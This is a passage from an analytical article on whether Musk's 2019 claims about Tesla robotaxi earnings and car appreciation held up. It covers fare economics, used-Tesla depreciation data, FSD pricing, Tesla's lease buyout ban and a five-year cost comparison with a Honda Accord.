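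Musk's plan to keep most Cybercabs is consistent with Lambert's objection. In October, according to Potter, Musk described the model as "primarily" for "transport as a service", in contrast to "the cars that you'd want to own". But a profitable fleet could still be for sale, contrary to what Lambert argues. Aircraft makers sell planes to profitable airlines, and a seller may prefer a certain price to an uncertain income. Even so, a buyer in such a market should expect an ordinary return, and $330,000 from a $40,000 car is far more than that.

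### What a million robotaxis would do to fares

So far, robotaxis have not lowered fares much. Between Obi's April 2025 and year-end surveys, Waymo's average fare fell from $20.43 to $19.69, while Uber's rose from $15.58 to $17.47. Competition seems to have affected human drivers more than fares. Drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived there, according to data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

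Waymo's California figures may be an early sign of too many cars. In the third quarter of 2026 it drove 18% more miles there than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles driven empty rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Preparations for new areas and the after-effects of a pause in highway driving could also explain these changes, though, and September was a record month for rides.

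Musk's million cars would need 45 billion paid miles a year. That is nearly 400 times what Waymo sells at its second-quarter pace, if the share of miles its cars drive empty is the same elsewhere as in California. The market may eventually be large enough. The consultancy McKinsey expects robotaxi revenue of up to $430 billion in 2035, according to Kunde (2026), in *Robotaxis*. A million cars charging $1 a mile would need only about a tenth of that, but in 2020 they would have had to find those passengers almost immediately.

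If the software had arrived on time, the first owners could have earned a lot. Musk's own formula gives $73,800 a year at $2 a mile, the low end of what he said ride-hailing cost. But that fare would have become harder to maintain as more cars were added.

Musk has since predicted much lower prices. At an event in October 2024, Tesla projected $0.30 to $0.40 a mile for autonomous transport. Quartr's *We, Robot 2024 summary* (2026) calls these "transport costs", which probably means what passengers would pay rather than what Tesla would spend, because Tesla's target for its own running costs is only 20 cents a mile.

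If half its miles are empty, a car that costs 20 cents a mile to run costs 40 cents per paid mile. A fare of 40 cents a mile would then leave no gross profit, and a fare of 30 cents would lose $4,500 a year. If the 30 to 40 cents is instead Tesla's cost per mile driven, a fare of $1 a mile would leave $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

A car that charges 40 cents a mile and costs 20 cents a mile to run makes only 20 cents a mile, even if it never drives empty. To make $30,000 a year, it would have to carry paying passengers for 150,000 miles, an average of 17 miles an hour, day and night.

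## What happened to the value of the cars

Teslas have lost value since 2019, as nearly all cars do, and faster than average. Some owners could have sold at a profit in 2021 and 2022, but a shortage of cars explains that much better than self-driving does.

The best depreciation figures come from iSeeCars, which tracks asking prices for used cars. iSeeCars (2026) looked at more than 950,000 five-year-old cars sold between March 2025 and February 2026. After adjustment for inflation, a Model 3 had lost 54.6% of its list price and a Model S 62.0%. The average car had lost 41.8% and a Honda Accord 30.5%. The Model 3 lost slightly less of its value than any other electric car in the ranking.

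The loss looks smaller without the inflation adjustment. iSeeCars' *Tesla Resale Value for 2026* (2026) puts the average price of a five-year-old Model 3 at $23,000. In April 2019, Tesla charged $39,500 for the Standard Range Plus, a cheaper version of the car. The five-year-old cars in these figures were new in about 2020 and 2021, so a car from April 2019 would usually be worth less.

### The boom of 2021 and 2022

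When Musk made his claim, Teslas were holding their value well. A Model S kept its value more than twice as well as the average petrol car, according to Loveday (2019). About a year later, InsideEVs reported that a used Model 3 was only $4,720 cheaper than a new one, while the average EV lost 52% of its value in three years. Used Model 3s took 29.3 days to sell in the spring of 2020, faster than any other used car that iSeeCars tracked, according to Fortune (2020).

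Used Tesla prices then rose, and for a while some of the cars gained value. In March 2022 the average used Model S cost $75,475, which was $22,612 more than a year earlier, and some used Teslas had sold for more than the price of a new one.

Many cars that could not drive themselves also gained value. The typical used car gained 26.2% in the year to August 2021, according to Morris (2021), and the average Mercedes G-Class, a large luxury off-roader, gained $45,992. Carmakers could not get enough parts during the pandemic, so they built fewer cars, and people who could not get a new car bought a used one. TFLcar (2026) recalled that this raised the resale value of "virtually every car out there".

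The price of a used Model S rose about 43% that year, more than the typical used car. Over roughly the same period, Tesla raised the price of a new Model S from about $80,000 to nearly $100,000, which let sellers of used ones ask for more. FSD still needed a supervising driver, as it had in 2019. Used prices then fell even as the software improved, which suggests that buyers had not been paying extra for the prospect of self-driving.

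### The fall and the partial recovery

The table gives iSeeCars averages, mostly as reported by Teslarati, Fortune (2024), Electrek (2026) and CarPro's *Used EV Car Prices Rise Again Led By Tesla* (2026).

| Date | Average used Model 3 | Average used Model S |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | – | about $52,900 |
| March 2022 | – | $75,475 |
| Early 2023 | $42,633 | – |
| August 2024 | $25,931 | – |
| June 2025 | about $25,100 | about $46,700 |
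| January 2026 | $25,701 | $51,249 |
| June 2026 | $28,520 | $52,787 |

The 2026 averages cover cars one to five years old, so they no longer include any car from 2019. They measure the average price of a fairly recent Tesla, which can rise even if every individual car loses value.

Tesla itself caused much of the fall. It cut the price of a new Model Y by 29% within a few months, according to *Elon Musk is willing to bet Tesla’s profits on eventual ‘tremendous economics’* (O'Kane and Trudell, 2023). Few people will pay $45,000 for a used car if a new one costs $40,000, so a cut like this lowers the resale value for everyone who already owns the model. Used Teslas lost 4.8% of their value in the weeks after the first cuts of 2023, while EVs in general lost 1.8%. Over six months the Model 3 lost 21.5%, the fastest fall of any model, while used cars as a whole lost 4.7%, Teslarati reported.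 InsideEVs also traced the wider fall in used EV prices to Tesla's cuts.

By October 2023 the average used EV was 33.7% cheaper than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). The Model S had lost $18,596, nearly as much as it had gained in the year to March 2022. Prices fell again in the year to June 2025, when the Model S lost 15.8%. Fortune (2025) suggested that Musk's politics had put buyers off and that interest in EVs had weakened generally.

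As used Tesla prices fell, Musk repeated his claim that the cars would gain value. After Tesla's earnings call in April 2023, the Cowen analyst Jeffrey Osborne wrote that Musk had "recycled" earlier comments, including the one about "vehicles being an appreciating asset", and questioned them all. On the call, Musk said that Tesla could sell its cars for no profit and make "tremendous economics" later through autonomy. His confidence in self-driving therefore gave Tesla a reason to cut prices, which made its customers' cars worth less. In August 2024, the average used Model 3 was 24.8% cheaper than a year earlier, the largest fall of any model. At Tesla's robotaxi event that October, Musk again argued that a car that drove itself would be worth more because it could be used five or even ten times as much.

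Used Teslas have since recovered some of their value. iSeeCars (2026) found that their average price in the first quarter of 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier, while other used EVs had lost 10.3% and petrol cars 2.8%. By June a used Model 3 cost 13.5% more than a year earlier, while used cars overall cost 1.3% less. A car could even gain value as it aged. *Tesla Model 3 Resale Value* (Clark, 2026) cites Kelley Blue Book figures that put a 2023 Model 3 at $24,800, which was $893 more than a year earlier but $6,918 less than in 2023.

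Petrol prices are a better explanation for most of the rise than the driverless rides Tesla began in January 2026. The war in Iran pushed the average American petrol price to $4.56 a gallon in May, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tesla’s Cybertruck is now the fastest-selling used truck in the country*, and used EVs cost nearly 10% more in September than a year earlier. Prices of used hybrids and EVs together rose 11.9% in the first half of the year, Carscoops' *Used Hybrid And EV Prices Have Jumped $3,600* (2026) reported. Used luxury car prices rose 12.6%, so fuel does not explain the whole rise.

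The differences between Tesla's models are also evidence against self-driving as the main cause. If it were, the Model Y should have gained most, because it is first in line to join the robotaxi service. It gained the least of the four main models in the year to June, at 12.0%, while the Model X gained 17.5%. CBT News' *Tesla Model X tops used-car market as hybrids outpace EV growth* noted that Tesla has stopped making the Model X and the Model S. This probably makes used ones more attractive to people who still want one.

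Self-driving may still have contributed. Every Tesla model in Electrek's table gained value between September 2025 and January 2026, before the jump in petrol prices, while most other EVs lost value. Better software could be one reason, but buyers may also have been returning after the political backlash, and Tesla's prices had already fallen a long way. Demand for used Teslas has been more mixed since then. In the autumn, three Teslas were among the five used cars with the largest yearly price increases, but no Tesla was among the ten fastest-selling used EVs (Lynton, 2026, *Used EVs Are Selling Faster Than Gas Cars, but Tesla Isn't Leading*). Used Tesla sales fell 5.4% from September to October, while used EV sales as a whole rose (Nedelea, *Americans Bought More Used EVs In October. Fewer Of Them Were Teslas*).

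### What FSD adds to a used car

Tesla at first raised the price of its FSD software, as Musk had told buyers it would, from $5,000 in April 2019 to $10,000 in 2020, $12,000 in January 2022 and $15,000 that September. It then cut the price to $12,000 in September 2023 and $8,000 in April 2024. In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would stop selling FSD as a one-time purchase after 14 February and offer it only by subscription, which then cost $99 a month.

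Someone who bought FSD for $5,000 in 2019 therefore paid a third of its peak price. But FSD normally stays with the car in a private sale, so the owner could profit only by finding a buyer who would pay more for the car. The iSeeCars averages combine cars with and without FSD, so they cannot show how much of the FSD price sellers get back.

The subscription limits what a sensible buyer would pay for the software in a used car. Three years at $99 a month cost $3,564, and a subscriber can cancel at any time. A seller who paid $5,000 for the software could hope to recover at most about 70%, and one who paid $15,000 about 24%. A higher subscription price would raise those limits. The seller of a 2019 car would probably recover less, because Hardware 3 cannot run the software that newer Teslas use.

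### The cars Tesla took back

Tesla acted on its own forecast by barring customers who leased a Model 3 from buying their cars, which it wanted back as robotaxis. "You don't have the option of buying," Musk said at Autonomy Day. Tesla later extended the ban to all its models.

Tesla sold many of the returned cars to new buyers instead of using them as robotaxis, according to *Musk took leased cars back so Tesla could use them as ‘robotaxis’*, a May 2025 Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg. The investigation drew on four people familiar with Tesla's retail operations. Tesla often added FSD or an acceleration upgrade by software first, then charged thousands of dollars more than the previous driver would have paid to keep the car. One of the four said this was an easy way to "jack up the price". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

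Michael Minick, a former Tesla salesman, said the company would not let cars "just sit on lots and lose value". An owner who believed the 2019 forecast would have expected them to gain value. A returned Model 3 that was about to earn $30,000 a year would have been worth keeping, and Tesla could judge better than anyone how close the self-driving software was to being ready.

Tesla also profited from the ban on lease buyouts, even without robotaxis. A lease usually fixes the price at which the driver can buy the car at the end. If used-car prices rise during the lease, the driver can buy at the fixed price and resell at a profit. The first three-year Model 3 leases ended in spring 2022, close to the peak of the market and in the only period when the cars appreciated, so the ban gave that profit to Tesla instead of the drivers.

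On 27 November 2024, after used prices had fallen, Tesla announced that customers with new leases could buy their cars. Joseph Yoon, an analyst at the car-data company Edmunds, thought Tesla most likely wanted to avoid being left with used cars that were losing value. Tesla's *Lease-End Options* now tells American customers that their cars "may be eligible for purchase", for the price plus a fee of up to $350.

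Tesla could sell the cars without giving up on robotaxis, because it could sell an old car at a high price in 2022 and build a better one when the software was ready. Reuters found that the practice appeared to be legal. Neither point excuses what Tesla told its customers. Joe Mendenhall, who leased a Model Y for three years, said staff told him at both the start and the end of the lease that Tesla needed the car for its robotaxi fleet. He later learned that Tesla had sold it.

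It is unclear how many people the ban affected. Tesla has leased more than 314,000 cars worldwide since 2019, but Reuters could not establish whether the ban applied outside the United States. Tesla's explanation convinced some investors. As late as October 2024, the investment firm Ark suggested that Tesla could start its taxi service partly with cars coming off lease.

### Was it "financially insane" to buy another car?

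Musk's advice covered every other make, so a Honda Accord is a fair comparison, although it is cheaper and less powerful. The example below compares a well-equipped Accord to a Model 3 Standard Range Plus with FSD. Both owners buy in April 2019, drive 12,000 miles a year, sell after five years and earn nothing from taxi rides.

| | Model 3 with FSD | Honda Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $44,500 | $30,000 |
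| Federal tax credit | −$3,750 | – |
| Resale value | −$20,200 | −$20,850 |
| Electricity or petrol | $2,250 | $5,450 |
| Maintenance | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| **Cost over five years** | **$24,600** | **$18,200** |

The resale values come from applying iSeeCars' 2026 depreciation rates to the 2019 prices, so they are in 2019 dollars. This assumes that FSD loses value as fast as the rest of the car. Running costs are based on electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, petrol at $3 a gallon, 33 miles per gallon for the Accord, and maintenance at 3 cents a mile for the Tesla and 6 cents for the Accord. The comparison leaves out insurance, sales tax and interest.

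The Accord costs $6,400 less over five years, or about $1,300 a year. The Tesla costs $14,500 more to buy, and after five years the two cars sell for about the same. If the Tesla's next buyer pays nothing for FSD, the Accord's total saving grows to about $8,700. If petrol stays at its May 2026 peak of $4.56 for all five years, the saving shrinks to about $3,600.

Frank (2026), in *Consumer Reports Says EV Premiums Are Falling*, called fuel savings the biggest variable for EV owners. In this example, the Tesla saves $3,200 on fuel but depreciates by about $15,000 more than the Accord. Goreham compared EVs with hybrids and also found that depreciation outweighed the fuel savings, but put the extra loss at "tens of thousands of dollars". That is too high for a typical car, since the average five-year losses in the iSeeCars study differ by about $15,400.

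The Model 3 does better against a more expensive rival, the BMW 330i, which cost about $41,000 and was the car reviewers most often compared with it. If the BMW lost 41.8% of its value, the average for all cars, got 30 miles to the gallon on premium petrol at $3.60, and had the same maintenance costs as the Accord, it would cost about $27,900 over the five years, $3,300 more than the Model 3. Luxury cars usually lose more than the average, so the Tesla's real advantage was probably larger.

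Buying a Tesla and buying another car were therefore both reasonable choices in 2019. Only the taxi income could have made buying another car "insane". One year of that income would have exceeded any of these differences, even at the $16,000 to $18,000 an owner might have kept after Tesla's commission.

The sale date matters as much as the choice of car. If both owners had sold in spring 2022 for what they paid, the Accord would have cost about $5,400 over three years in fuel and maintenance. The Tesla owner would have come out about $1,300 ahead, because the tax credit was larger than the running costs. But an owner who still needed a car would have had to buy the next one at 2022 prices.
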